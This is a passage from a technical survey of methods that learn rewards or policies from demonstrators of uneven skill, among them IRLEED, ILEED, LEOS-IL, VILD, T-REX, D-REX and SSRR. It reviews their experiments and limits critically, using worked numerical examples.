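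Several settings also keep the biases small. In the control tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani multiplied the outputs of the bias networks by 0.01, trained these networks at a tenth of the main network's learning rate, and gave the penalty a weight of 0.01. For the Atari games, they left the biases and precisions unchanged for the first 300,000 of 1,000,000 training steps. These settings are reasonable if demonstrators mostly agree with the true reward. However, the recordings alone are not enough to determine how much of a disagreement is bias, so how much the learner treats as bias depends partly on these settings.

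### Results in a grid world

For the grid experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated groups of five demonstrators and collected 40 trajectories from each demonstrator. They drew each demonstrator's precision uniformly from a range that started at 0 and ended between 0.4 and 5. They drew the biases from a normal distribution centred on 0, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5 for each square of the grid. They combined 11 precision ranges with 11 bias sizes and ran each of the 121 settings with 100 random seeds.

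On average, the policy learned by IRLEED received 30.3% more reward than the policy that maximum-entropy IRL learned from naively pooled demonstrations. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators were precise but biased.

Some of this gain may come from the scale of the reward. The learned policies sampled actions with probabilities that depended on the estimated reward, so a larger reward made them more consistent. For example, the pooled policy for the two regular park visitors takes the path 79% of the time. Doubling the reward would raise this to 93% and increase the return by 18% without changing which route is better. IRLEED can produce a larger shared reward by assigning low precisions to the demonstrators. Scale alone is less likely to explain the gain in settings where the demonstrators were precise and biased, because pooling had already made the policy consistent there and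 the gain was large.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also compared the estimated rewards in one setting, the grid with three rewarded corners. Naive pooling overrated the corner that the demonstrators visited too often, and IRLEED removed most of the visible excess. This is direct evidence that IRLEED can improve the reward estimate as well as the policy, but it comes from a picture of a single setting. The researchers reported no measure of reward error across the other 120 settings.

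The simulation also favoured IRLEED. The demonstrators followed the model that the method assumes, and their biases were independent and centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out. Real operators with the same training might share a mistake, but the grid experiments did not include shared mistakes.

### Control tasks

In Cartpole, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft. Beliaev and Pedarsani created three demonstrators for each test by adding noise, a randomly generated bias or both to a trained network. They compared IRLEED with ordinary IQ, which pools the demonstrations, and with ILEED. The "online" learners could practise in the simulator, while the "offline" learners had only the recordings. The table gives average returns over 30 seeds for the biased demonstrators, where 1 is the return of the best demonstrator in the group.

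| Task and demonstrators | Average demonstrator | IQ, online | IRLEED, online | ILEED, offline | IQ, offline | IRLEED, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, noisy and biased | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Cartpole, precise and biased | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Lunar Lander, noisy and biased | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Lunar Lander, precise and biased | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

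IRLEED beat IQ in every row, both online and offline. It beat ILEED in three of the four rows and tied with it in the fourth, although Beliaev and Pedarsani write that it outperformed ILEED in all the suboptimal settings. The results support modelling bias, since ILEED models only noise and did particularly badly in Lunar Lander when the demonstrators were biased. With clean demonstrations, all the methods performed about as well as the best demonstrator, so the extra parameters did little harm there.

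The ratios are largest where the best demonstrator was poor. In the noisy and biased version of Cartpole, the best demonstrator earned 260, so a ratio of 1.56 means a return of about 405, compared with 500 for the best clean demonstrator. In the precise and biased version of Lunar Lander, offline IRLEED earned about 190, compared with 277 for the best clean demonstrator. IRLEED recovered much, but not all, of the return lost to the demonstrators' errors.

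These tests don't show whether the learned reward was right, because they measure only performance in the demonstrated task. Testing the reward would require changing the task, such as by using a heavier pole or stronger gravity, and then training a new policy on the learned reward alone.

### Atari games with human players

For the Atari games Space Invaders and Qbert, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. They averaged the results over five seeds.

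| Training data | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, program only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, program and humans | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, program only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, program and humans | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

Adding the human recordings hardly changed IQ's scores but raised IRLEED's by 18% in Space Invaders and 16% in Qbert. On the combined data, IRLEED scored on average 17% higher than IQ and 41% higher than ILEED. On the program's recordings alone, where there is only one demonstrator, IRLEED and IQ scored about the same, so IRLEED's advantage seems to come from how it combines sources.

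However, the humans were the better players. Their recorded games averaged 1,801 points in Space Invaders and 17,340 in Qbert, compared with 1,285 and 14,760 for the program. The human recordings were hard to use because they came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and a different sampling rate from the simulator. Learners trained on them alone did very badly, with ILEED scoring 0 in Qbert. IRLEED's extra parameters may therefore have adjusted for differences in recording as well as play, and a low precision for the human recordings may mostly reflect the screenshots. This adjustment is useful when combining data from several sources, but the results are weak evidence that the method can estimate human skill.

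The test also treated all the human players as one demonstrator. It could not show whether IRLEED distinguishes good players from poor ones.

### A simulated hopping robot

The last experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Three policies at different stages of training each supplied 1,000 recorded steps. The best policy had a return of 3,457, the partly trained one 2,121 and the barely trained one 216. Over 15 repetitions, IRLEED learned a better policy than IQ from the combined recordings, but both methods did better when trained on the best policy's recordings alone.

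The remaining gap gives an idea of how much it costs not to know who is skilled. Somebody who could identify the best source would do better to discard the other two than to let IRLEED estimate their skill. (In a task like this one, a barely trained policy falls over early, so its recordings contain little of the behaviour that the learner needs.)

In the Hopper environment, Beliaev and Pedarsani attached the bias networks to the part of the learner that chooses actions, not to the part that estimates value. The biases therefore described differences in how the three policies acted and could not be directly interpreted as differences in their goals.

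Beliaev and Pedarsani concede that the true reward is not the only one that maximises their likelihood, and that they cannot guarantee a better estimate of the reward than ordinary IRL. They examined reward recovery only in the grid world, because learned rewards are hard to interpret in more complex tasks. They also note that the method must learn a separate model for each demonstrator, and that both the model of demonstrators and the penalty on bias need further study. The experiments support IRLEED fairly well as a way to train policies from mixed data when each recording is labelled with its source, but they provide much weaker evidence that it recovers what the demonstrators wanted.

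### Later methods

Pan and colleagues also estimate skill together with a score for actions, but their method, LEOS-IL, defines demonstrator i's expertise level α_i as the probability that a recorded action comes from the optimal policy. Otherwise the action comes from a worse policy that all the demonstrators share.

The method first trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each recorded action. Suppose two demonstrators have levels of 0.9 and 0.1 and supply equal amounts of data. An action that only the optimal policy would produce comes from the first demonstrator 90% of the time, compared with 10% for an action that only the worse policy would produce. Given the levels, the learner can therefore convert the classifier's prediction into a probability that the action is optimal.

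Since the demonstrators' skill levels are unknown, the method starts with random ones. It then alternates between training the classifier with the current levels and updating each person's level to the share of their actions that now look optimal. If the estimated levels come out nearly identical, it starts again with new random values.

The classifier cannot identify which of the two policies is the good one, because swapping the labels "optimal" and "worse" and changing the levels from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same predictions about who produced what. To resolve this, Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check a few actions, and they reverse all the labels if most of the checked ones are wrong. They used five checks in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumption, the expert's answers supply information about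 what is good that the recordings do not contain.

The tests used six simulated demonstrators, each with 5,000 recorded actions. When the true levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the errors in the estimated levels were below 0.004. When they ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the errors were between about 0.03 and 0.13, so some were as large as the levels themselves. The method learns from differences between demonstrators, which were small in this second test. There, only 43% to 79% of the actions it first labelled optimal were optimal. Further training, during which the learner practised the task and updated its scores, raised this to between 88% and nearly 100%.

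LEOS-IL earned more reward than ILEED in all four robot tasks, at both ranges of skill. With a four-legged robot and widely varying skill, it earned about 6,085 compared with 1,428. The comparison favours LEOS-IL because the simulated data were a mixture of two policies, as LEOS-IL assumes, while ILEED assumes that mistakes are random. Pan and colleagues did not include IRLEED, which also allows for mistakes that are not random. LEOS-IL would fit a group of walkers who all make Ben's mistake at different rates. It would fit less well if one walker ignored mud and another always avoided the café, because the two would not share a worse policy.

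*Robots That Know What to Ask* assigns skill levels instead of estimating them. The robot asks a person to pay attention to particular features in a new set of demonstrations, and the learner assumes high precision for those features and low precision for the rest. This keeps the learner from confusing precision with reward, provided that people attend to those features.

A direct test of IRLEED's reward estimates would compare them with a known reward in a range of tasks, including some where the demonstrators share a bias. Kim and colleagues name IRLEED when they criticize likelihood methods, but the pooled learner in their experiments did not estimate anyone's precision or bias, so its poor results do not show how much IRLEED's estimates would have helped.

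## Skill that differs from situation to situation

IRLEED gives each demonstrator one precision for the whole task, so it cannot describe a chess player who is strong only in endgames. Records of real games suggest that the situation matters a great deal. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) examined 24.6 million decisions from amateur games and 880,000 from games between top players, all in positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these positions, which makes it possible to tell for certain whether a move threw away a win or a draw. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. In some positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

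### A skill score for each person and state

ILEED, the method of *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, tries to learn from recordings alone that someone is good in one state and poor in another. It describes each state and each demonstrator by an *embedding*, a short list of numbers. Each place in the list stands for a skill that the learner has to discover for itself. A neural network turns state s into a vector f(s), which gives the relevance of each skill in that state. Demonstrator i has a vector ω_i, which gives their ability at each skill. Their skill in state s is

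ρ_i(s) = σ(f(s)·ω_i), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The dot product multiplies relevance by ability for each skill and adds up the results. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the two skills are pastry and sauces, and a cook has ω = (3, −2). Her skill is 0.95 in a state that needs only pastry, with f = (1, 0), 0.12 in one that needs only sauces, with f = (0, 1), and 0.73 in one that needs both, with f = (1, 1). Because the formula adds up abilities, her strength in pastry partly makes up for her weakness in sauces, even in a dish that a bad sauce would ruin.

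The score determines how often the demonstrator follows the best policy π*. If |A| is the number of available actions, then

π_i(a | s) = ρ_i(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ_i(s)) / |A|.

In state s, demonstrator i acts as the best policy would with probability ρ_i(s) and otherwise picks an action at random. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, ILEED represents the best policy as a mixture of bell curves and divides their variances by ρ_i(s). A less skilled operator's movements therefore scatter more widely around the same centres.

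Unlike in the Boltzmann model, a disastrous mistake is as likely here as a harmless one.

### One good demonstrator against three poor ones

Suppose a state offers four actions, and the best policy always picks the same one. A demonstrator with a skill of 0.8 picks that action with probability 0.8 + 0.2/4 = 85% and each of the others with probability 5%. With a skill of 0.2, the probabilities are 40% and 20%. Now suppose the first demonstrator picks action A, and three other demonstrators, each with a skill of 0.2, all pick action B.

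| If the best action is | Probability that the first picks A | Probability that the other three pick B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.0068 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.4³ = 0.064 | 0.0032 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.0004 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.0004 |

If all four actions were equally likely to be best at the outset, A now has a probability of 63% and B 30%, although three of the four demonstrators chose B. The skilled demonstrator's choice multiplies the odds in favour of A by 17, while each of the others' choices only doubles the odds in favour of B. Five demonstrators of their skill would have to choose B to make it more likely than A.

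### Learning the policy and the scores together

In practice, the skills and the best policy are unknown. ILEED uses gradient steps to adjust the policy, the state embeddings and the demonstrators' vectors together, to make the recorded actions as likely as possible.

When ILEED updates the policy, each recorded action counts in proportion to the probability that it came from the best policy and not from a random pick. Writing π for the learner's current policy, this probability is

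w = ρ_i(s) π(a | s) / π_i(a | s).

At first the learner's policy gives every action the same probability, and the weight w of a choice equals the demonstrator's skill. Once the policy always picks A, a choice of A has a weight of 94% if the demonstrator's skill is 0.8 and 50% if it is 0.2. Any other choice has a weight of 0.

The skill update raises a demonstrator's score in a state when they pick an action that the current policy makes more likely than random choice would, and lowers it when they pick one that the policy makes less likely. The learner has built this policy from everyone's recordings, so a high score means that the demonstrator's choices agree with the recordings taken together.

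Even unlimited recordings from one state do not determine the scale of the skill scores. A demonstrator who picks A 85% of the time may have a skill of 0.8, if the best policy always picks A, or a skill of 1, if the best policy picks A only 85% of the time. Demonstrators who pick A 40% of the time have a skill of 0.2 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the ratio between the skills is four to one in both.

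Links between states can fix the scale. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* proves this under certain conditions for a learner that already knows the true state embeddings, and gives an example with three states and three actions. One outer state uses only the first skill, the other uses only the second, and the middle state uses both. Each demonstrator is perfect at one skill and poor at the other. In the middle state, neither demonstrator ever takes one particular action, which random choice would produce a third of the time, so both must have a skill near 1 there. A demonstrator who is poor at one skill can reach that level only by being excellent at the other. This fixes the scale everywhere, and the learner recovers the best policy. Behavioural cloning would average the two demonstrators and take the favoured action 60% of the time in the outer states, compared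 with 80% for the best policy.

When the state embeddings aren't given, the learner must estimate them too. ILEED can use a second training signal that rewards embeddings that make the next state predictable from the current state and action. This signal made almost no difference in the simpler grid experiments.

### What the 23 comparisons tested

According to the paper, ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with an average gain of 7%. The count appears to cover 16 settings in simulated grids and 7 with people operating a robot arm. In the published figures, which are rounded, ILEED did better in 13 of these settings, the same in 8 and worse in 2.

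In all 23 settings, ILEED gave each demonstrator a single skill level because letting skill vary by state had not improved performance. The experiments therefore did not test state-dependent skill.

Some of ILEED's gains also seem to have little to do with telling demonstrators apart. In one grid task with moving obstacles, all ten demonstrators had the same skill of 0.99, yet ILEED scored 0.94 and behavioural cloning 0.63. In the robot task, two good, two average and two poor operators had steered the arm to place a square nut on a rod. When the training data came from only one of these pairs, ILEED's success rate was about 7 or 8 percentage points higher than the strongest cloning method's. With two pairs the gain was 3 or 4 points, and with all six operators both methods succeeded 78% of the time. These are averages over three runs, and the smaller datasets left more room for improvement,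 but a method that gains by recognising skill should gain most from the mixed data.

A separate experiment tested state-dependent skill directly. The learner had to unlock a door, pass through a gap in a strip of lava and cross an empty room. Each of three simulated demonstrators had mastered one of these tasks and mostly acted at random in the other two. The table shows average reward.

| How often demonstrators acted well outside their speciality | Best demonstrator | Behavioural cloning | ILEED, one skill per person | ILEED, skill varies by state |
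|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When the demonstrators were true specialists, letting skill vary by state made a large difference, and the learner combined their strengths into a policy better than any single demonstrator's. Its remaining failures were mostly at the door. The conditions were favourable, because two demonstrators acting at random rarely agree, which makes the specialist easy to identify. The researchers did not check whether the estimated scores matched the true ones in each state, which they list as future work.

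### Skill estimates from chess players

ILEED also estimated skill from real chess games. The data were positions with only kings and pawns, taken from about 10 million games by players rated between 1,000 and 2,000 and divided into five groups by rating. From the weakest group to the strongest, the estimated skills were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329.

The order is correct, which would happen by chance one time in 120. However, the top two groups are nearly tied, and the paper gives no margins of error. The researchers also used the players' ratings to form the groups, so the test doesn't show that ILEED could rank individual players.

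These scores may not measure good play. They measure how closely each group's moves match ILEED's own policy, which is too weak to be a good standard. It lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move according to a strong chess program's evaluation, compared with 4.00 for behavioural cloning and 12.30 for random moves. Stronger players may score higher simply because their moves are more predictable.

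### Scoring actions as well as people

Pan and colleagues object that real mistakes follow patterns and are rarely uniformly random. They also argue that ILEED's scores become unreliable when demonstrators visit different parts of the environment. Besides each person's expertise level α_i, their method, LEOS-IL, learns a score f(s, a) for each pair of state and action. The score is the probability that the pair came from the optimal policy, if that policy and the shared worse one supplied equal amounts of data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular person's action was optimal are

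α_i / (1 − α_i) × f(s, a) / (1 − f(s, a)).

For an action with a score of 0.8, this gives a probability of 97% if the demonstrator's level is 0.9 and 31% if it is 0.1.

Under this model, the quality of a person's actions can vary from state to state, because the two policies visit some states more often than others. But the person's level multiplies the odds by the same factor in every state, so someone who is better than a colleague in one state is better in all of them. Unlike ILEED, LEOS-IL cannot represent two cooks when one is better at pastry and the other is better at sauces.

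After fitting the scores to the recordings, the learner practises the task and receives −log(1 − f(s, a)) as its reward for each action. Meanwhile, it keeps retraining the scores, using the highest-scoring share of the recorded actions as good examples and its own attempts as bad ones. It stops choosing new good examples once the selection settles. In the test where demonstrators acted optimally only 5% to 15% of the time, a four-legged robot trained this way earned a reward of 5,932, compared with 3,316 without the repeated selection of good examples.

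Pan and colleagues set the share of good examples to 10%, the true share of optimal actions in that test, so the learner was given the group's average skill. Setting the share at 20% reduced the return to 1,757, while 5% reduced it only to 5,888, so a user who doesn't know the average skill is better off guessing low.

### Separating intention from execution

The earlier *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every demonstrator intends the action the optimal policy would choose, but that noise changes the action they actually take. The actions taken follow a bell curve centred on the intended action, and its spread measures the person's lack of skill. The learner estimates each person's spread together with a reward function and a policy.

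The learner infers the action a demonstrator intended by combining the recorded action with a prediction from the current reward. Suppose the predicted steering angle is 10°, with a standard deviation of 2°, and the recorded angle is 16°. If the driver's own noise has a standard deviation of 1°, the best estimate of the intended angle is 14.8°. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4°, the estimate is 11.2°. The less steady the driver, the further the learner moves its estimate from the recorded angle towards the predicted one.

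VILD learns one spread per person and assumes it is the same in every state. Tangkaratt and colleagues also tested it with noise that broke this assumption by varying over time and growing with the size of the movement. For a simulated running robot, VILD scored 4,394, compared with 2,664 for the best rival method, but it scored only 1,159 without the step that uses recordings of apparently skilled demonstrators more often when updating the reward. In tests where the noise matched the model, VILD ranked the ten simulated demonstrators accurately but estimated the spread poorly for the least skilled.

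### From skill estimates to a reward

ILEED outputs a policy but no reward function. VILD learns a reward, but Tangkaratt and colleagues tested only the policy trained with it, on the task the demonstrators had performed. LEOS-IL uses its action scores as a reward, but Pan and colleagues state that their aim is to learn a good policy, not to recover a reward or transfer it to new environments.

The LEOS-IL score measures how well an action distinguishes good behaviour from bad, which can be very different from the action's value. If good and bad drivers both always stop at red lights, and reach them equally often, stopping gets a neutral score of 0.5, however important it is. Even a trivial habit gets a score near 1 if only good drivers have it.

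One way to get a reward from ILEED would be to treat its estimated policy as the behaviour of a single excellent demonstrator and apply ordinary IRL. The result would depend on how much of the recorded behaviour ILEED had attributed to skill and how much to the policy. If the estimated best policy always picks A, the Boltzmann model can fit it only by making A's advantage as large as possible. But the same recordings also support a best policy that picks A 85% of the time and each alternative 5%. The log-odds of A over an alternative are then 2.8, so with a precision of 1, A is better by 2.8.

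Alternatively, a reward learner could keep the original recordings and use the scores to set each person's precision in each state. In the four-action example, the log-odds of the best action over another one are 2.8 for a skill of 0.8 and 0.7 for a skill of 0.2. Each figure combines precision with a difference in value, so a high ILEED score can mean that the person is careful or that the best action is much better than the others. The ratio of the two figures, about four to one, is more useful, as it was with the two charging bays. The learner could thus use ILEED's scores to decide how much more weight one person's choice deserves than another's in a given state, but not to determine how much the choice matters.

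Lerner includes skill that varies by state in a model of reward. Each state on a path adds the person's precision times the reward in that state to the path's log-probability. Recordings of one demonstrator are not enough to tell which factor is the reward. Recordings of several demonstrators with the same reward provide more information, but if everyone's precision halves in fog, a learner with no other restrictions can fit the recordings equally well by halving the rewards in foggy states. In a small grid, Lerner could pick out the right parameters from a short list when the simulated agents followed his model. He planned to use recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game to test how well the learned rewards generalise, but did not run the test.

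### When most demonstrators make the same mistake

Agreement is good evidence of skill only if demonstrators make their mistakes independently. In the four-action example, three demonstrators with a skill of 0.2 all pick the best action 6.4% of the time and the same wrong action 2.4% of the time, so when they agree, they are probably right. But if they all learned the same bad habit, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

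Suppose four drivers each reach an icy bend ten times and can take it in four ways. The first always brakes before the bend, which is correct. The other three always brake in the bend because the same instructor taught them to.

A learner might give each driver one skill level for all states. If long records from other roads show that the first driver's skill is 0.8 and each of the others' is 0.2, each round of four choices favours early braking by about 2.1 to 1, as in the table above. After ten rounds, the odds are about 1,900 to 1 in favour of early braking, which is the correct action.

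A learner that can choose each driver's skill separately in each state reaches the opposite conclusion. If late braking is best, it can give the three drivers a skill of 1 in the bend and the first driver a skill of 0. The three choices of late braking then have probability 1, and the first driver's choice has probability 1/4. If early braking is best, the learner can reverse these skills, so the first driver's choice has probability 1 and the other three have a combined probability of 1/64. Each round therefore favours late braking by 16 to 1, and after ten rounds the odds are about a trillion to one. Letting skill vary by state allows a learner to recognise specialists, but it can also lead the learner to mistake a shared error for a speciality.

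ILEED is between these two learners. A driver's vector ω_i has to fit every state, so ILEED can't assign the three drivers high skill in the bend if the bend's embedding is close to those of other states where they did badly. This protection weakens if the network can give icy bends an embedding unlike that of any other state.

LEOS-IL would handle this case better. Its overall levels would rate the first driver above the others everywhere, so an action that only he takes would get a high score. In Pan and colleagues' hardest test, at least 85% of every demonstrator's actions came from the same worse policy, but the method still learned to prefer the better policy with the help of an expert's checks. Those checks can only reverse all the labels at once, so they can't correct an error in a single state. LEOS-IL would therefore make errors in chess positions like those Anderson and colleagues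 found, where the stronger players blunder more often.

VILD assumes that the drivers' errors are centred on the best action. If all the drivers steered too far in the same direction, the estimated reward would peak at the wrong angle, much as a shared bias becomes part of the shared reward in IRLEED.

Wrong skill scores would harm reward inference most in states like the icy bend. A learner that used them would give the three drivers' choices the most weight where those choices are wrong, and would infer that late braking has value in itself.

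Detecting the problem requires knowing which actions are right. Chess positions with six pieces or fewer have been solved, including many king-and-pawn endgames like those ILEED's developers used. Comparing ILEED's scores with these solutions would show whether it gives high scores to players who choose correct moves or to players who choose popular ones.

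## Rankings, confidence scores and the skill of those who give them

Most tasks have no list of correct actions against which to check a demonstrator. In chess, for example, computers have solved only small endings. But a spectator who couldn't name the best move can often tell which of two games went better. Several methods use such judgements instead of estimating the demonstrator's skill.

### Learning a reward from ranked attempts

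Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. It starts from a set of recordings that someone has ranked from worst to best, and trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state so that better recordings get higher totals. If R(τ) is the total for recording τ, the model's probability that recording j is better than recording i is

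P(j beats i) = exp(R(τ_j)) / (exp(R(τ_i)) + exp(R(τ_j))).

When the ranker places j above i, the loss for that pair is −log P(j beats i). Training minimises the sum of these losses over the ranked pairs.

This is the Boltzmann formula with a precision of 1, applied to the ranker's choice between two recordings rather than the demonstrator's choice between actions. The loss doesn't depend on how likely the demonstrator was to take any action, so T-REX requires no estimate of the demonstrator's skill. It also doesn't require the actions themselves, only the states they led to.

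For example, suppose two people cross a wet park to the café. The first steps in four puddles and the second in two, and a ranker prefers the second walk. Let the reward be a weight w for each puddle. At w = 0 the walks tie, so the model gives the second walk a 50% chance of being better and the loss is 0.69. At w = −1 the totals are −4 and −2, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore makes the weight negative, and a planner that uses it will look for a route with no puddles, which neither walker took. This is how T-REX can outperform the best demonstration. Maximum-entropy fitting would instead match the walkers' average of three puddles, so it would make the weight positive if random walks hit fewer than three.

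A ranking also rules out the zero reward, under which every pair would tie. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) calculates how quickly comparisons narrow down a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Each comparison divides the possible weights in two and excludes one side. If the divisions are random, each comparison on average halves what remains, so seven exclude about 99% of the possible weights. Comparisons between similar recordings exclude less, because they divide the weights in nearly the same place.

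Brown, Goo and colleagues tested T-REX on three simulated robots and eight Atari games. For each Atari game, they used 12 recordings of a program playing at different stages of its training. The learned policy beat the best recording in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. The researchers also checked whether the learned reward could predict the true scores of much better play than the training data contained. The predictions were good in five games and poor in Pong, Q*bert and Hero.

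### When a ranking misleads

A ranking gives the order of the recordings but not the reasons for it. Suppose the walk with two puddles took ten steps and the walk with four puddles took six. The better walk has four more steps and two fewer puddles, so the first training update raises the weight on steps twice as much as it lowers the weight on puddles. A planner with these weights might choose a route that wanders around the park to add steps. The learner could correct this if it also had a long walk with many puddles that the ranker had placed last.

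Something similar happened in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Hero, T-REX scored 0, while the best recording scored 13,235. In Q*bert, T-REX scored about 32,300, compared with 800 for the best recording, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board. No recording contained this trick, and the policy performed very well even though the learned reward predicted the true score poorly.

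If a learner improves over time, the order of their recordings can serve as a rough ranking, so nobody has to rate them. When Brown and colleagues ranked the robot recordings by how long the program had been training, most of the resulting policies did about as well as policies learned from the true ranking. This method assumes that later attempts are usually better, which may not be true of someone who has picked up a bad habit.

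### Rankings from added noise

Ranking recordings by hand is tedious, and people may struggle to rank attempts of similar quality. Brown, Goo and Niekum therefore developed Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which generates its own ranking. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs it at several noise levels. At a noise level of 25%, for example, the policy picks a random action a quarter of the time. D-REX ranks noisier runs below less noisy ones and uses T-REX to learn a reward from this ranking.

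D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that adding noise makes the copied policy steadily worse. In two robot tasks and seven Atari games, performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, though these figures come from the best of three training runs. The exception was Pong, where it averaged −9.5 and the demonstrations averaged 3.7.

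Brown and colleagues also derive a condition under which a policy trained on the learned reward is certain to beat the demonstrator. A simplified version assumes that the learned reward is wrong by at most e in every state and that the learner finds the best policy for it. The true return of that policy is then at most 2e/(1 − γ) below the best possible. With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2, so the learner is sure to beat any demonstrator whose return is more than 2 below the best possible. The guarantee requires a more accurate reward when the demonstrator is better.

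D-REX can learn the wrong reward even when its assumption that noise makes a demonstrator worse is true. Ben, who always takes the field because he ignores mud, earns 1.5 per trip on average. Random choice would earn 1.25, so noise does make a copy of Ben worse. But the noise replaces walks through the field with walks along the path at the same rate on muddy and dry days, so D-REX gives muddy and dry walks through the field the same score. It therefore infers a mud weight of 0, the same mistaken weight that Ben acts on.

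D-REX works for Ann, who slips on a quarter of her trips. Comparing a copy of Ann with random choice gives a mud penalty of about 40% of the café's weight. The true figure is 50%, but any penalty above 25% is enough for a planner to take the path on muddy days. In this example, D-REX corrects random slips but treats a consistent error as a preference.

### Learning how much noise hurts

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, criticise D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. They prove that with one run at each of three levels, the loss is lowest when the middle run's total reward is halfway between the other two. This is true whether the levels are 0%, 50% and 100% or 0%, 1% and 100%, so a run with 1% noise can get the halfway value although it should be almost as good as the run with no noise.

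The researchers measured how noise affected trained policies in five Atari games and five robot tasks. An S-shaped curve fitted the results almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX assumes. Their method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without knowing the true reward:

1. An ordinary IRL algorithm infers a provisional reward and policy from the demonstrations.
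2. The learner runs this policy at different noise levels and scores each run with the provisional reward.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the scores.
4. It trains a new reward so that each run's total matches the height of the curve at that run's noise level.

SSRR also adds noise while it learns the provisional reward, to make that reward more reliable for noisy runs. Chen and colleagues measured how well each learned reward's totals correlated with the true totals. This tests reward recovery more directly than the trained policy's performance does. They tested D-REX both on its usual runs and on the runs SSRR generates.

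| Simulated robot | D-REX, usual runs | D-REX, SSRR's runs | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

Most of the improvement came from the better runs for Hopper, but SSRR's runs made D-REX worse for Ant, so the curve was essential there. The correlations are high, but they were measured only on runs of the same robot in the same environment, where a reward can be accurate for the wrong reasons.

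The researchers also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. The arm succeeded on 75% of its strokes, compared with 20% for the ordinary IRL algorithm, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's.

SSRR still assumes that noise makes the demonstrated behaviour worse, so it has the same problem with Ben. A muddy walk through the field and a dry one are equally likely to come from a noisy run, so the noise levels give the learner no reason to score the muddy walk lower. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) identifies two further problems. The damage from noise depends on whether it occurs at an important moment, and noisy runs cover only some of the ways to do badly. The paper tests more systematic ways of making a policy worse and reports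 correlations that were similar or better.

### Confidence scores and labelled failures

A person can score individual steps instead of ranking whole recordings. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, define a *confidence score* as the probability that a recorded state and action came from an optimal policy. The learner weights each step by its score divided by the average score. If the average is 0.4, a step scored 0.8 gets a weight of 2 and a step scored 0.1 gets a weight of 0.25. With accurate scores, the weighted recordings have the same mix of states and actions as the optimal policy.

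People need to score only a small part of the data, and in one version of the method a classifier learns to predict the rest. Wu and colleagues argue that the scorers need not be skilled. A basketball fan, for example, can recognise good play without being able to dribble.

But a confidence score doesn't quite measure quality. As with the action scores in LEOS-IL, stopping at a red light doesn't raise the score if good and bad drivers both always stop. A person who knows that stopping is right would probably still score it close to 1.

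Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, add that a cautious scorer may give the same demonstration a lower score than an optimistic one, and that noise need not make a demonstration worse if it was already random or malicious. Their method learns the confidence scores from a small set of ranked demonstrations. It tries an imitation update with the current scores and checks how well the resulting model ranks the small set. It then adjusts the scores in the direction that would have improved the ranking and repeats the update with the new scores.

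Zhang and colleagues prove that the ranking loss never rises, provided that imitating the weighted data and improving the ranking move the model in similar directions. They report better policies than those from earlier methods, even when none of the demonstrations was optimal. However, the quality of the scores depends on the quality of the small ranking, because it is the only evidence about which behaviour is better.

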